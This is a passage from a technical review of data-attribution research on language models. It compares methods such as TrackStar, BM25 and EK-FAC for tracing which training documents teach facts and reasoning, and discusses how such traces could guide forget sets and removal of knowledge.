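| T-REx, labelled sentences | – | – | +0.52% |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but a training step on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer about 2.5 times as much as a step on BM25's. The labelled T-REx sentences, which do state the fact, also had less effect than TrackStar's passages.

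The gap remains when only the top sentence counts, at +0.89% for the labelled sentences and +1.90% for TrackStar, so it isn't due only to comparing ten retrieved sentences with the 2.5 that T-REx labels for the average fact. It also remains with two other wordings of the questions. TRAK did badly in this larger search, with a reciprocal rank of 0.001 across all 19.6 million sentences, compared with 0.401 when Chang and colleagues added only 300 wrong sentences per question.

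### What the other passages contain

Some influential passages don't state the fact but give the model grounds to guess it. For example, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The passage TrackStar ranked highest was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California who writes about human rights in Ethiopia. The next was a comment on a song by an Ethiopian singer, Alemayehu Eshete. Neither passage mentions Shumye, but both associate his first name with Ethiopia.

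Other passages give examples of the same relation with different names. For the question "Whom is Disneyland named after?", the top passage said that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. This may teach the model that places are often named after their founders, making "Walt Disney" a more likely answer.

A few passages support the fact indirectly. When asked for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the model answered Dutch, and the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam. Others are unrelated to the fact. The top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded advertised a podcast about comics and video games.

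The mix of passages in the top ten depends on how common the fact is. For facts whose two names appear together in 100 to 1,000 C4 passages, close to 40% of the top ten passages entailed the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one name. Partial matches were more frequent for rarer facts, which fits the idea that the model relies on associations when its training data contains little about someone.

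The share of entailing passages also fell for the most common facts, those with 10,000 passages or more, where one might expect it to be highest. Chang and colleagues suggest that some of these facts are errors in the data, such as the claim that something called "City" is in the United States. They also suspect saturation, in which the model learns very common facts early in training and has small gradients for them by the end.

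### Why entailing documents can score low

Saturation affects the tail-patch as well. Suppose a single document taught the model a fact and raised the probability of the right answer from 1% to 95%. Another training step on that document might raise it to 95.2%. The tail-patch score would be 0.2 percentage points, although removing the document from the corpus would lower the probability by 94 points. A forget set depends on what the model would lack without the document, but the tail-patch measures the effect of training the finished model on it again.

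Chang and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because the labelled sentences fall further behind TrackStar's choices on facts the model already knows, where saturation should be worse. When the model got a T-REx fact wrong, the labelled sentences had 77% of the effect of TrackStar's choices (+1.10% against +1.42%), compared with 46% when it got the fact right (+0.32% against +0.69%).

The tail-patch test also favors gradient methods. TrackStar selects passages whose gradients resemble the question's, and a training step on a passage moves the parameters along that passage's gradient, so TrackStar has some built-in advantage over BM25 on this test.

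*TRAK* found a similar gap by removing texts and training again, so the tail-patch test alone doesn't explain the gap. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) checked the test directly by comparing tail-patch scores with full retraining after removing the top documents. It concluded that the tail-patch, which takes less compute, was meaningful. It studied open-ended generated text, though, and saturation may be a bigger problem for a single well-known fact.

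In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value, and varied how many differently worded documents taught each fact. TRAK found about 90% of the documents when each fact had one, but fewer than 10% when each had 50. TrackStar's recall stayed below 35% throughout, while BM25 did well because each function had a unique name.

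Part of the problem is in the formula for the gradient. The standard training loss for a word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to that word. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)). Their gradients are related by

$$\nabla L_{\text{standard}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

If the model has learned that the function returns a certain value, it predicts that value with a probability p close to 1. The word's gradient is 1 − p times as large as the gradient of its log-odds, so at p = 0.99 it is only a hundredth as large. The word that states the fact then contributes almost nothing, and the gradients of the surrounding words outweigh it.

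When Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document, recall rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. In one case, with 50 documents per fact, it rose from 0.01 to 1.00. The log-odds also gave results up to 4.9 times better on FTRACE-TREx when methods were tested by retraining without the documents they had picked. Some of the apparent gap between entailment and influence therefore arises because gradient methods miss documents that did teach the fact. Yu and colleagues worked with fine-tuned models and invented facts, so it is unclear how much of the gap in C4 this explains.

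### Does the gap close in larger models?

TrackStar more often found passages that entail a fact as Chang and colleagues' models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, and as each model trained for longer. The researchers take this as a sign that more capable models rely more on text that actually states a fact. If so, in a larger model, a forget set of entailing documents should miss less of the text that a fact depends on. Alternatively, the gradients of better models may be easier to search, even if the models rely on the same kind of text.

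Their largest model is also small by current standards, and it answered only 32.4% of the T-REx facts correctly. It was trained on 160 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), while recent open models have trained on nearly 30 times as many. The trend may hold at that scale, but extrapolating that far from three models would be a guess.

### Invented articles and exact wording

*DATE-LM* (2025), a newer benchmark, argues that earlier fact-tracing tests were heavily biased towards shared wording. To make the search harder for methods that only match words, it adds a test that uses coherent but false alternatives to real facts. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a gap similar to the one Chang and colleagues found. Passages that resembled the question in the model's internal representations looked relevant to a judge but had much lower tail-patch scores than passages chosen using gradients.

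For *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) used language models to write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, and trained nine open models on them. They also made "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic, names and much of its wording but delete or change the facts needed to answer questions about it. A method that matches topics will rank an anti-document high even though the document doesn't support the answer.

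On plainly worded questions, the best existing search method put a correct source in its top ten 55.7% of the time. Li and colleagues trained a ranker that uses the model's internal states along with the text, which raised the rate to 77.2%. When questions asked about the fact indirectly, the rates were only 12.0% and 17.7%. Such rankings can find invented articles that support an answer, but Li and colleagues say that a high rank doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. The benchmark also counts paraphrases of an article as correct, so it can't show which version the model learned from.

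*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does a much simpler search over far more text. It finds exact matches between an answer and the full training data of the OLMo models, which for the largest model is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The system sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so it can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. It keeps the longest and most unusual matching phrases, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and takes about 4.5 seconds per answer.

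The system can show where a phrase such as "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair" appears in the training data. It can also match text other than facts, and in one case it found a word-for-word match for a calculation in a competition maths answer. But it misses paraphrases that taught the same fact, and a common phrase may match documents that had no effect on the answer. Its developers warn against treating the matches as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it.

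### From a trace to a forget set

A developer who wants to remove a fact could start with a word search and have a language model check the results, as FASTTRACK does. A forget set needs nearly every document that taught the fact, and this method is less complete than its benchmark scores suggest. Reciprocal rank depends only on the first correct document, and recall at 10 needs only one in the top ten.

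Even a complete list of the documents that state a fact would leave out some of its support, most seriously the documents that only imply it. Akyürek and colleagues point out that a model can infer that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence saying he was born in Honolulu. Influence methods can help find such documents, as they did with the poet born in Amsterdam.

Even with no pages about Alemayehu Shumye in its training data, a model might still guess that he died in Addis Ababa from what the corpus says about Ethiopian names. To prevent this, the developer would have to delete much of that text, which would damage a lot of harmless knowledge for the sake of one guess. Such guesses are less of a problem for a fact like the Beinecke's opening date, because nothing in the library's name suggests 1963. Many of the answers in T-REx are countries, languages or occupations, for which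 a good guess is often right. The gap between entailment and influence may therefore be smaller for arbitrary facts than Chang and colleagues' averages suggest.

Chang and colleagues didn't retrain their model because they considered it too expensive at the scale of C4, so they can't say what fraction of the model's knowledge the entailing passages would capture. Park and colleagues' figure of 12% comes from retraining, but is probably too low for a complete removal because mT5 had already been trained on Wikipedia. For a hazardous fact, the safest use of a trace is to combine the entailing documents with the influential ones that imply the fact, then train at least a small model without them to see whether it can still produce the fact.

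## Influence estimates for reasoning and factual questions

Ruis and colleagues compared facts and procedures directly by estimating how much each of 5 million documents influenced a model's answers to factual and mathematical questions. Tracing facts alone can't show whether procedures depend on more documents than facts do, or on different ones. The study's results are the main evidence for the claim that facts depend on few documents and reasoning on many, but one of the results is evidence against it.

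### How EK-FAC makes the calculation possible

The influence formula requires the inverse of the Hessian, a table that would have 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. In 2018 George and colleagues published an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), and in 2023 Grosse and colleagues adapted it to large language models.

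A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, one for each pair of an input and an output, so a table comparing every weight with every other would have about 280 trillion entries. But the gradient of a weight at each word is the strength of its input multiplied by the error signal at its output. If inputs and error signals vary independently, two smaller tables can replace the large one, one for how the inputs vary together and one for how the error signals do. Each has about 17 million entries.

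That assumption is only roughly true. EK-FAC therefore uses the small tables to find the main directions in which the gradients vary, then measures how large the gradients are in each direction. To apply the inverse, it adds a small constant to each measured size, which avoids dividing by nearly zero, and then divides by the result.

The method treats each layer as independent and covers only the feed-forward layers, leaving out attention, which moves information between words. Even with these simplifications, Ruis and colleagues had to estimate about 70 billion numbers for a model with 7 billion parameters and about 320 billion for one with 35 billion.

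Using EK-FAC, Grosse and colleagues found that larger models draw on text that is more abstractly related to the answer. For a slope question, code that computes the slope of any line is more abstractly related than a page that happens to contain the same numbers. If this trend holds, a forget set chosen by matching words will miss more of the relevant text as models grow. Facts may be an exception, because Chang and colleagues found that the top-ranked passages stated the fact more often for larger models.

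### The questions and the documents

Ruis and colleagues studied two models from Cohere's Command R series, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters (7B and 35B), trained on the same data. Ranking the whole corpus for one question would take about as much compute as training the model, because the method needs a gradient from every document. So they took six documents from each batch that the models had seen in training, for a total of 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, or about 2.5 billion tokens.

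Each model answered 40 reasoning questions. The 7B model answered 20 two-step arithmetic problems, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and 20 slope questions. The 35B model answered the same slope questions and 20 linear equations, such as 5x + 21 = 91. The researchers chose kinds of problem that each model got right at least 80% of the time, and asked it to work step by step. They measured influence on the whole solution, including the steps.

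Each model also answered 40 factual questions, half of them correctly, and 16 of these questions were the same for both models. Another 20 control questions per model resembled the others but required no reasoning or recall. In one, the model only had to repeat the slope of a line, given as −22. In another, it had to repeat the name and height of the tallest mountain on the planet Zog, both given in the question.

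The models that answered the questions had been fine-tuned to follow instructions better. Ruis and colleagues scored only pretraining documents, so the study leaves out anything the models learned about slopes during fine-tuning.

### Overlap between questions

If a model uses one method for every slope question, the same documents should help with all of them, so the documents' influence scores should correlate across questions. Ruis and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.06 between pairs of factual questions for the 7B model and 0.03 for the 35B model. For pairs of slope questions, the average was 0.32 for the 7B model, and one pair reached 0.96 for the 35B model.

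With 5 million documents, even a correlation of 0.01 is statistically significant, so the size of the correlation matters more than its significance. The scores could also correlate just because the written answers look alike. The researchers therefore counted how many pairs of questions of the same kind had a higher correlation than any pair matching that kind with a different one. For the 35B model's slope questions, for example, a pair's correlation had to exceed 0.30.

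| Questions | Pairs above the highest correlation with another kind |
|---|---|
| 7B, arithmetic | 84 of 190 |
| 7B, slopes | 120 of 190 |
| 35B, slopes | 138 of 190 |
| 35B, linear equations | 34 of 190 |
| 7B, facts | 5 of 780 |
| 35B, facts | 0 of 780 |

Most pairs of slope questions pass this test, but few pairs of linear equations do. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the correlations between linear equations come mainly from superficial similarities. The model also solved these equations less reliably.

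Layout affects the other correlations too. Two slope solutions from the 35B model that differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89. Two from the 7B model had the same answer and almost the same wording, but one had fewer line breaks, and their correlation was 0.55. The highest correlation between two factual questions was 0.63, for one asking the chemical symbol for gold and one asking what a housefly larva is called. Both answers were short and put the key word in quotation marks.

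But layout and wording can't explain all of the correlation. The control question about the slope of −22 uses much of the same language as the real slope questions, yet the average correlation between its scores and theirs was only 0.05. For slopes and some of the arithmetic, the model probably draws on shared documents about the procedure. Some of those documents likely also affect how it sets out an answer, so a forget set built from the scores would include text about presentation as well as method.

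### Influence per nat

Ruis and colleagues found that the top-ranked documents had more total influence per nat of information in the answer for most factual questions than for reasoning questions. This was true for documents with positive and negative influence, no matter how many top-ranked documents they counted. On average, then, the models relied less on each document when reasoning.

The totals also varied much more between factual questions, and a few were lower than those for reasoning questions. Both differences, in size and in variation, were larger in the 35B model. That model's factual questions were more obscure, but this doesn't fully explain the result, because influence was still larger and more varied in the 35B model when the researchers compared only the questions that both models had answered.

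The method leaves out attention, so influence per document may look low because the method picks up only part of it, and not because many documents contribute. Other researchers have linked some forms of reasoning to attention, and Ruis and colleagues suggest studying how this relates to the low scores. If training documents teach reasoning partly by changing the attention layers, the comparison understates their influence on reasoning.

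### Where the answers appear

Ruis and colleagues also searched the 500 highest-ranked documents for each question, the top 0.01% of the sample, to see whether they contained the answer. They searched the top 100 by keyword and used Command R+, a more capable Cohere model, to search all 500. They then checked the hits by hand. For reasoning questions, they also counted an answer as present if its steps appeared in separate documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

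For the 7B model, the answer appeared in the ranked documents for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the 35B model, it appeared for 30% and none. The 7.4% comes from two answers, although two out of 40 would be 5%. The answer to the question about the world's tallest mountain appeared in the documents ranked 1, 4, 6 and 7, the first of which was a list of trivia questions. Some of the factual answers were in documents in other languages, including a Portuguese news story about a young climber on Everest.

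An answer can't rank highly if it isn't in the sample, so the researchers also searched a random part of the remaining documents. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to individual steps in documents ranked below the top 500. They also found one further complete answer, split between two documents that ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st out of 5 million. So the training data contained these calculations, but other documents influenced the model's solutions more.

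The evidence for slopes and linear equations is much weaker, because that search found only three answers to steps across both kinds of problem. If the sample contains almost none of the relevant calculations, their absence from the top of the ranking is weak evidence of how the model solves the problem.

Counting individual documents also gives a smaller difference between factual and reasoning questions. For the 7B model, 35 of the 73 documents known to contain the answer to a factual question were in the top 0.02% of the rankings, compared with 9 of the 43 known to contain the answer to a single step of a reasoning question. For the 35B model, the counts were 15 of 17 and 4 of 7. These shares are probably too high, because the researchers searched the top of the rankings more thoroughly than the rest. Documents with factual answers still rank higher, but documents with a step of the calculation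 are sometimes influential too.

### Slope formulas and code

The documents that ranked highly for slope questions often explained how to find a slope. One was a JavaScript function that takes two points and returns the equation of the line through them. Another was a multiple-choice question whose answer was the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). Such documents were in the 7B model's top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions, and in the 35B model's top 100 for all 20.

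Ruis and colleagues identified by hand seven documents that calculate the slope in code and 13 that give an equation for it. Of these 20 documents, 18 appeared in the 7B model's top-100 lists. Only eight appeared in the 35B model's lists, but they appeared 51 times in all. The larger model's repeated use of a few documents in the sample fits a shared procedure, but not the idea that every document adds only a little.

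For linear equations, the top documents were less clearly about the method. Command R+ was more than five times as likely to label them as containing unsolved linear equations as to label them as solving a linear equation of the right form. This is another sign that the scores for this task reflect surface resemblance.

Code and technical discussions were also more common among the influential documents than in the training data as a whole. For reasoning questions, StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied about 50 times its expected share of the top 50 documents for the 7B model and 62 times for the 35B model. For factual questions, a collection of maths and trivia supplied 27 times its expected share for the 7B model and 16 times for the 35B model. Wikipedia supplied five times its expected share for the 7B model and six times for the 35B model.

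It is harder to say what the models get from the code. Code was also over-represented among the documents that made the reasoning answers less likely, and among the top documents for control questions that needed no reasoning. Its influence may come partly from its structure or layout. Training models with different amounts of code is a more direct test of whether code improves reasoning.

### The top share in the larger model

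Influence per document and overlap both seem to fit the usual summary that reasoning questions depend on a broader set of documents than factual ones. But in the 35B model, the top documents held a larger share of the influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones, so by this measure reasoning depended on a narrower set.

Ruis and colleagues found that influence near the top of each ranking roughly follows a power law, which means that the document at rank r has an influence proportional to r⁻ᵃ. A larger value of a means that influence falls faster from one rank to the next. If the same law held for a whole long list, with a below 1, the share held by its top fraction q would be about

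$$\text{top share} \approx q^{\,1-a}$$

With a = 0.5, the top 1% of documents would hold 10% of the influence, and with a = 0.6 they would hold about 16%. (These values are invented, and the real ones may differ.)

In the 35B model, influence fell slightly faster with rank for reasoning questions than for factual questions. The 7B model showed a similar small difference when only the reasoning questions it got right were included, but not when all the questions were.

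They offer two explanations. One is that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, in which case factual answers would draw on a broader set of documents than reasoning does. They point out that the answer to a factual question often appeared several times near the top of the ranking. This explanation also fits the frequency counts, in which models knew common facts much better than rare ones.

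The other explanation is noise. For the reasoning question with the steepest fall, the highest-ranked document was unrelated to the question. An error of a given size changes the top share more when the true scores are low, as they seem to be for reasoning. But nobody has shown that noise accounts for the whole difference, and it would be wrong to dismiss this result while accepting others based on the same scores.

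| Measure | What the study found | Does it support "facts few, reasoning many"? |
|---|---|---|
| Influence per document | Usually higher for facts | Partly, since it measures strength and not number |
| Overlap | Close to zero for facts, high for many slope pairs | Partly, since it shows that documents are shared |
| Share held by top documents | Higher for reasoning in the 35B model, no overall difference in the 7B model | No |
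| Captured fraction | Not measured for pretraining documents | No evidence |

Of the study's three measures, the top share is the most direct measure of whether a model depends on few or many documents. The results better support the narrower claim that each fact has its own influential documents, while questions that use the same procedure share theirs.

### What a small sample can miss

All these results come from a sample of a proprietary corpus. Suppose, for illustration, that the sample holds 0.25% of the corpus. Each document then has a 99.75% chance of being left out, and the chance that the sample misses all n documents that state a fact is 0.9975ⁿ.

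| Documents in the corpus | Expected number in the sample | Chance that the sample has none |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 25 | under 0.001% |

A 0.25% sample of the corpus would almost always miss a fact that only five documents state. The researchers found 30 documents with answers near the top of the 7B model's rankings for its 40 factual questions, or 0.75 per question, which would mean about 300 such documents per question in the whole corpus. The 15 found for the 35B model would mean about 150 per question. These are rough averages that a few common facts could dominate, but they suggest that even the factual answers in this study may have depended on hundreds of documents.

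Scaling up the 20 slope documents in the same way gives about 8,000 in the full corpus. That is probably too low, because the researchers looked for them only near the top of the rankings. A list of 8,000 documents is long but possible to compile, though it might still omit documents containing the ordinary subtraction and division that a slope question needs.

Sampling also explains why influence varied so much between factual questions. If a fact appeared in 1,000 documents, the sample would contain an average of 2.5 of them, with a standard deviation of about 1.6, so the number would vary widely by chance. If a procedure appeared in 100,000 documents, the sample would contain an average of 250, with a standard deviation of about 16, which is only 6% of the average.

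More seriously, a small sample can distort the top share. Suppose that 100 documents state a fact and together have half of the positive influence on the answer, while the other half is spread thinly over the rest of the corpus. 78% of samples contain none of the 100, so their share is zero. If a sample contains one of them, that document has about 80% of the sample's influence. Over many samples, the share averages about 18%, compared with the true 50%. Sampling would distort the share much less for a procedure taught by many thousands of documents, so it could partly explain the contrary result in the 35B model. Ruis and colleagues don't test this explanation.

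They do consider a different sampling problem, which is that reasoning might depend on documents so rare that the sample missed them. The influence scores for reasoning would then be low because those documents were absent, and the right conclusion would be the opposite of theirs.

They think this is unlikely for three reasons. First, the top documents are clearly relevant to the reasoning questions, while many answers to individual steps are in the sample but have little influence. Second, the scores correlate strongly between questions of the same kind. Third, the control questions, which look similar but need no reasoning, mostly don't show the same pattern. They add that a model is unlikely to need rare documents for something as common as subtracting and multiplying small numbers.

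The first reason is the most convincing, at least for slopes and arithmetic. The correlations are weaker evidence because they show only that questions share documents within the sample, and rarer documents outside it could still matter more. The comparison with control questions provides little evidence about linear equations, because most correlations between those questions were no higher than their correlations with other kinds of question.

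The chance that the sample misses decisive documents also depends on whether questions share them. If each of the 60 different reasoning questions had its own set of 100 decisive documents, the chance of missing all 60 sets would be about one in 3 million. If all the questions of each kind shared one set of 100, the chance of missing all three sets would be 47%. Given the study's results, it is therefore very unlikely that the models retrieve a separate memorised solution for each problem. The results are weaker evidence against a small set of especially useful documents shared by all questions of one kind.

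### Social and scientific reasoning

The reasoning questions in this study were all simple mathematics, and Ruis and colleagues say future work should check other kinds, such as inductive reasoning. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, extended the approach to questions about science and everyday social life. They cite the earlier study as showing that knowledge tasks tend to rely on fewer documents, although its result suggests otherwise.

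They used OLMo3-7B, an open model whose training text is public, and sorted web pages and documents from PDFs into 576 bins, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats. One bin, for example, held questions and answers about social life. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each bin, about 5.7 million in all, and scored them with TrackStar, the gradient-based method that Chang and colleagues used for facts. They then averaged the scores within each bin to see which kinds of text support the model's performance on each of four multiple-choice tests.

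Matlin and colleagues used SocialIQA and ARC-Challenge as tests of reasoning. SocialIQA asks about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations, and ARC-Challenge asks school science questions. To test knowledge, they used the social science and STEM parts of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

SocialIQA's profile was very different from those of the other three tests, with correlations of 0.22 or less. Its positive influence was spread more evenly over topics and formats, and came from text about literature and social life, whereas the others' came mostly from technical documentation and similar text. The bin with the strongest influence on SocialIQA was an odd category, customer support about literature, which consists mainly of short, conversational pages. The same bin had negative influence on both MMLU tests.

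This doesn't show a general difference between reasoning and knowledge, because ARC-Challenge had a profile much like those of the knowledge tests. That similarity is unsurprising, since science questions often need facts as well as inference. The study also left out the separate collections of code, mathematics, arXiv papers and Wikipedia, because its categories were designed for web pages. Similar sources were prominent among the influential documents for mathematical reasoning, so leaving out these collections may have changed the profiles for the science tests.

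Matlin and colleagues tested the scores using unlearning. For each topic, they made the model unlearn the 200 documents with the highest influence on a test, and compared the result with unlearning 200 random documents from the same topic. They repeated the comparison three times in each of 24 topics. The table gives the median extra loss of accuracy from unlearning the influential documents. The effect size is the mean difference divided by its standard deviation.

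| Test | Accuracy before | Extra loss (points) | 95% interval | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 80.3% | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 | 0.39 |
| MMLU STEM | 59.7% | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 | 0.23 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 75.2% | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 | 0.09 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.4% | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 | −0.29 |

Only on SocialIQA did unlearning the influential documents clearly do more damage than unlearning random ones. On ARC-Challenge, the model did slightly better after unlearning the influential documents. The paper's summary that unlearning influential documents "usually" does more damage somewhat overstates these results.

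Even the effect on SocialIQA is small. Each question has three options, so chance is about 33%, and the extra 1.6 points are about 3% of the model's performance above chance. This gives no sign that any of these 200-document sets accounts for most of the ability. The 3% is not strictly a captured fraction, however, because Matlin and colleagues used unlearning instead of retraining and compared two forget sets instead of starting from the full model.

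The unlearning process itself also caused some of the damage. Unlearning 2,000 documents chosen at random from the whole corpus lowered accuracy about as much as unlearning a typical single topic did, and on ARC-Challenge it lowered accuracy more.

The researchers also checked whether restricting the forget set to one topic concentrated the damage on the intended test. They ran trials on a few promising topics and kept the best. For SocialIQA, this concentrated the damage about 2.2 times as well as taking the most influential documents regardless of topic. For MMLU Social Sciences, it did much worse than ignoring topics. Influence scores can help find text that matters for an ability, but they aren't reliable enough to choose a forget set without trying it out.

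### How well the scores predict removal

The strongest check of EK-FAC in Ruis and colleagues' study used fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 questions from DROP, a reading test that includes counting and subtraction, then removed 2,000 examples and fine-tuned the original model again. Accuracy was 57% after removing random examples, 43% after removing those ranked highest by TracIn, and 38% after removing those ranked highest by EK-FAC. On RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, they removed 2,500 of 10,000 examples, and accuracy was 81%, 79% and 74%, respectively. Each result is an average of five runs.

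The scores therefore identify examples that matter more than random ones. Compared with removing a random quarter of the data, removing the quarter chosen by EK-FAC eliminates about a third of the above-chance performance on DROP and about an eighth on RACE. The original model had already learned to read and subtract during pretraining, so this test can't measure how much those abilities depend on any set of pretraining documents.

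Influence scores have also been a poor guide to which documents to remove when a model is trained from scratch. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a position paper without new experiments, describes a study in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the text that made a model produce toxic language. The model had 160 million parameters and was trained on 1 billion tokens. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

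Part of the trouble was that the scores applied to whole documents. Toxic passages could raise a document's score, but so could common function words and isolated unusual words in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues instead corrected for influence on harmless text and penalised only about 2% of the tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. Procedures may present a similar problem if the useful part of a document is a single formula or worked example. Deleting the whole document would then remove much harmless text, and scoring whole documents might rank many of the useful ones too low.

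It is also unclear how stable the rankings are across models. Ruis and colleagues compared their two models' scores for 36 questions that both had answered and found an average correlation of only 0.02. The highest was 0.19, for a question about the capital of Belgium, even though both models gave exactly the same answer. They interpret this as evidence that the larger model relies on very different documents than the smaller one, in line with what Grosse and colleagues found about abstraction.

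Noise could produce the same result. The high correlations between slope questions show that the scores are consistent within one model, but they would also be consistent if the same error affected all of them. Comparing two models of the same size, trained on the same documents from different random starting points, would help to separate a real effect of size from an unstable method. If those models' rankings also disagreed, a forget set chosen with one model might not work for another, even when both had learned from the same text.

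Ruis and colleagues suggest removing influential documents from part of a 7-billion-parameter model's pretraining data and retraining the model, but they describe this as extremely expensive. With smaller models, researchers can choose what goes into the corpus and train many times.

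## Training models on controlled data

Researchers who write some of the training text know exactly which documents contain a fact, and they can change the number of those documents while keeping everything else the same. Using invented facts avoids the problems of counting documents in a web corpus, because invented facts aren't famous and a model can't have learned them from a page the researchers missed.

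Researchers can study skills the same way, by removing every direct example of a skill from the training data and testing whether the model still learns it from the rest.

### What a single exposure does

Hoyeon Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, added invented facts to the pretraining of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. (A different Chang team built TrackStar.) They had GPT-4 write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They resumed training from saved copies of the models, adding these passages to the original data. The models saw 40 passages once, another 40 ten times in identical form, and the remaining 40 in ten different wordings, with 100 training steps (about 4 million tokens each) between appearances.

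After every step, Chang and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to the correct ending of test sentences. Some of these sentences came straight from the passage, some reworded it, and some required the model to combine several parts of it. The probability jumped soon after each exposure, then fell as the model trained on other text. It didn't fall all the way back between exposures, so the gains from the ten exposures accumulated. Identical copies of the passage produced larger gains than reworded copies, but those gains faded faster, and by step 2,000 the probabilities were similar for both.

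The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one. But a copy of the model that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from an exposure than a copy that had trained on 170 billion.

The forgetting followed a simple curve. If t₁ and t₂ are two numbers of steps since the last exposure, then

$$\text{change in the share of the gain retained} \approx -a\,\log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

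For the 7-billion-parameter model, a was between 0.14 and 0.26, so the model lost roughly a fifth of its original gain each time the number of steps grew tenfold. Extending the lines to zero, Chang and colleagues estimated that the gain would be gone after between 72 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens. For the 1-billion-parameter model, most estimates were between 13 billion and 135 billion. These are long extrapolations, because they had followed the models for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure.

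They call the resulting limit a "learnability threshold". If a fact appears less often than this, each gain disappears before the next, and the model never learns the fact however long it trains. In a corpus of 3 trillion tokens, a limit of 72 billion tokens corresponds to about 40 evenly spaced appearances, and a limit of 1.1 trillion to about three. Those would be the minimum for any progress, and a model may need many more before it can give the answer. Chang and colleagues measured probabilities and didn't test whether the models could produce the facts.

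If they are right, the gap between appearances matters more than the total number. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with *Hubble*, a set of open models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. They inserted text such as book passages, biographies and test questions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The models could forget text that appeared early and never came back. They also memorised a text better when it appeared in the smaller corpus, so a document count means little without the size of the corpus.

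### Filling a model with biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, studied how much a model can store if it trains only on facts. They generated up to 20 million imaginary people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Because the choices were random, they could measure knowledge in bits. A birth city picked from 200 possibilities contains log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and a whole person contains 47.6 bits, excluding the name.

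An exposure is one appearance of a fact in training, in any wording. One pass through the web might expose a model to the capital of the United States a million times. Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters could store about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. A 10-million-parameter model could therefore store the details of roughly 420,000 people after 1,000 exposures and half as many after 100.

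Those figures fall sharply when the model has other things to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mixture in which one eighth of the tokens came from useful biographies and the rest described 100 million other people, each of whom hardly ever appeared. After 100 exposures to the useful biographies, the models had stored up to 20 times less information from them, which would leave about 10,000 people in the example. When the other seven eighths described the same 1,000 people over and over, the amount stored from the useful biographies didn't fall, because learning so few people left the models with capacity to spare.

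Putting a special marker at the start of every useful biography cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. A web address at the top of a page might have the same effect, because the model can learn which sites are worth remembering. If so, 100 pages from a well-regarded reference site may teach a fact that 100 scattered forum posts don't, and a forget set should prioritize the reference pages.

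They also found that models with no feed-forward layers still stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, so attention layers can hold facts. Ruis and colleagues left attention layers out of their influence estimates and saw this mainly as a risk for their reasoning results. The estimates may also have missed some of the influence on facts, although a model with both kinds of layer might not store facts in its attention layers.

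### One wording or several

A model can memorise a sentence and still fail to answer a question about it. To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about some of the people, and then asked about the rest. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), a model trained on a single version of each biography answered 9.7% of these questions correctly. A model trained on five wordings of each biography, with the sentences shuffled, answered 96.6% correctly.

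*Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2023) tested these changes separately. Adding more wordings helped, as did repeating the person's full name in place of "he" or "she", and even adding French translations. Shuffling the sentences helped only when there were several wordings, and made things worse with just one.

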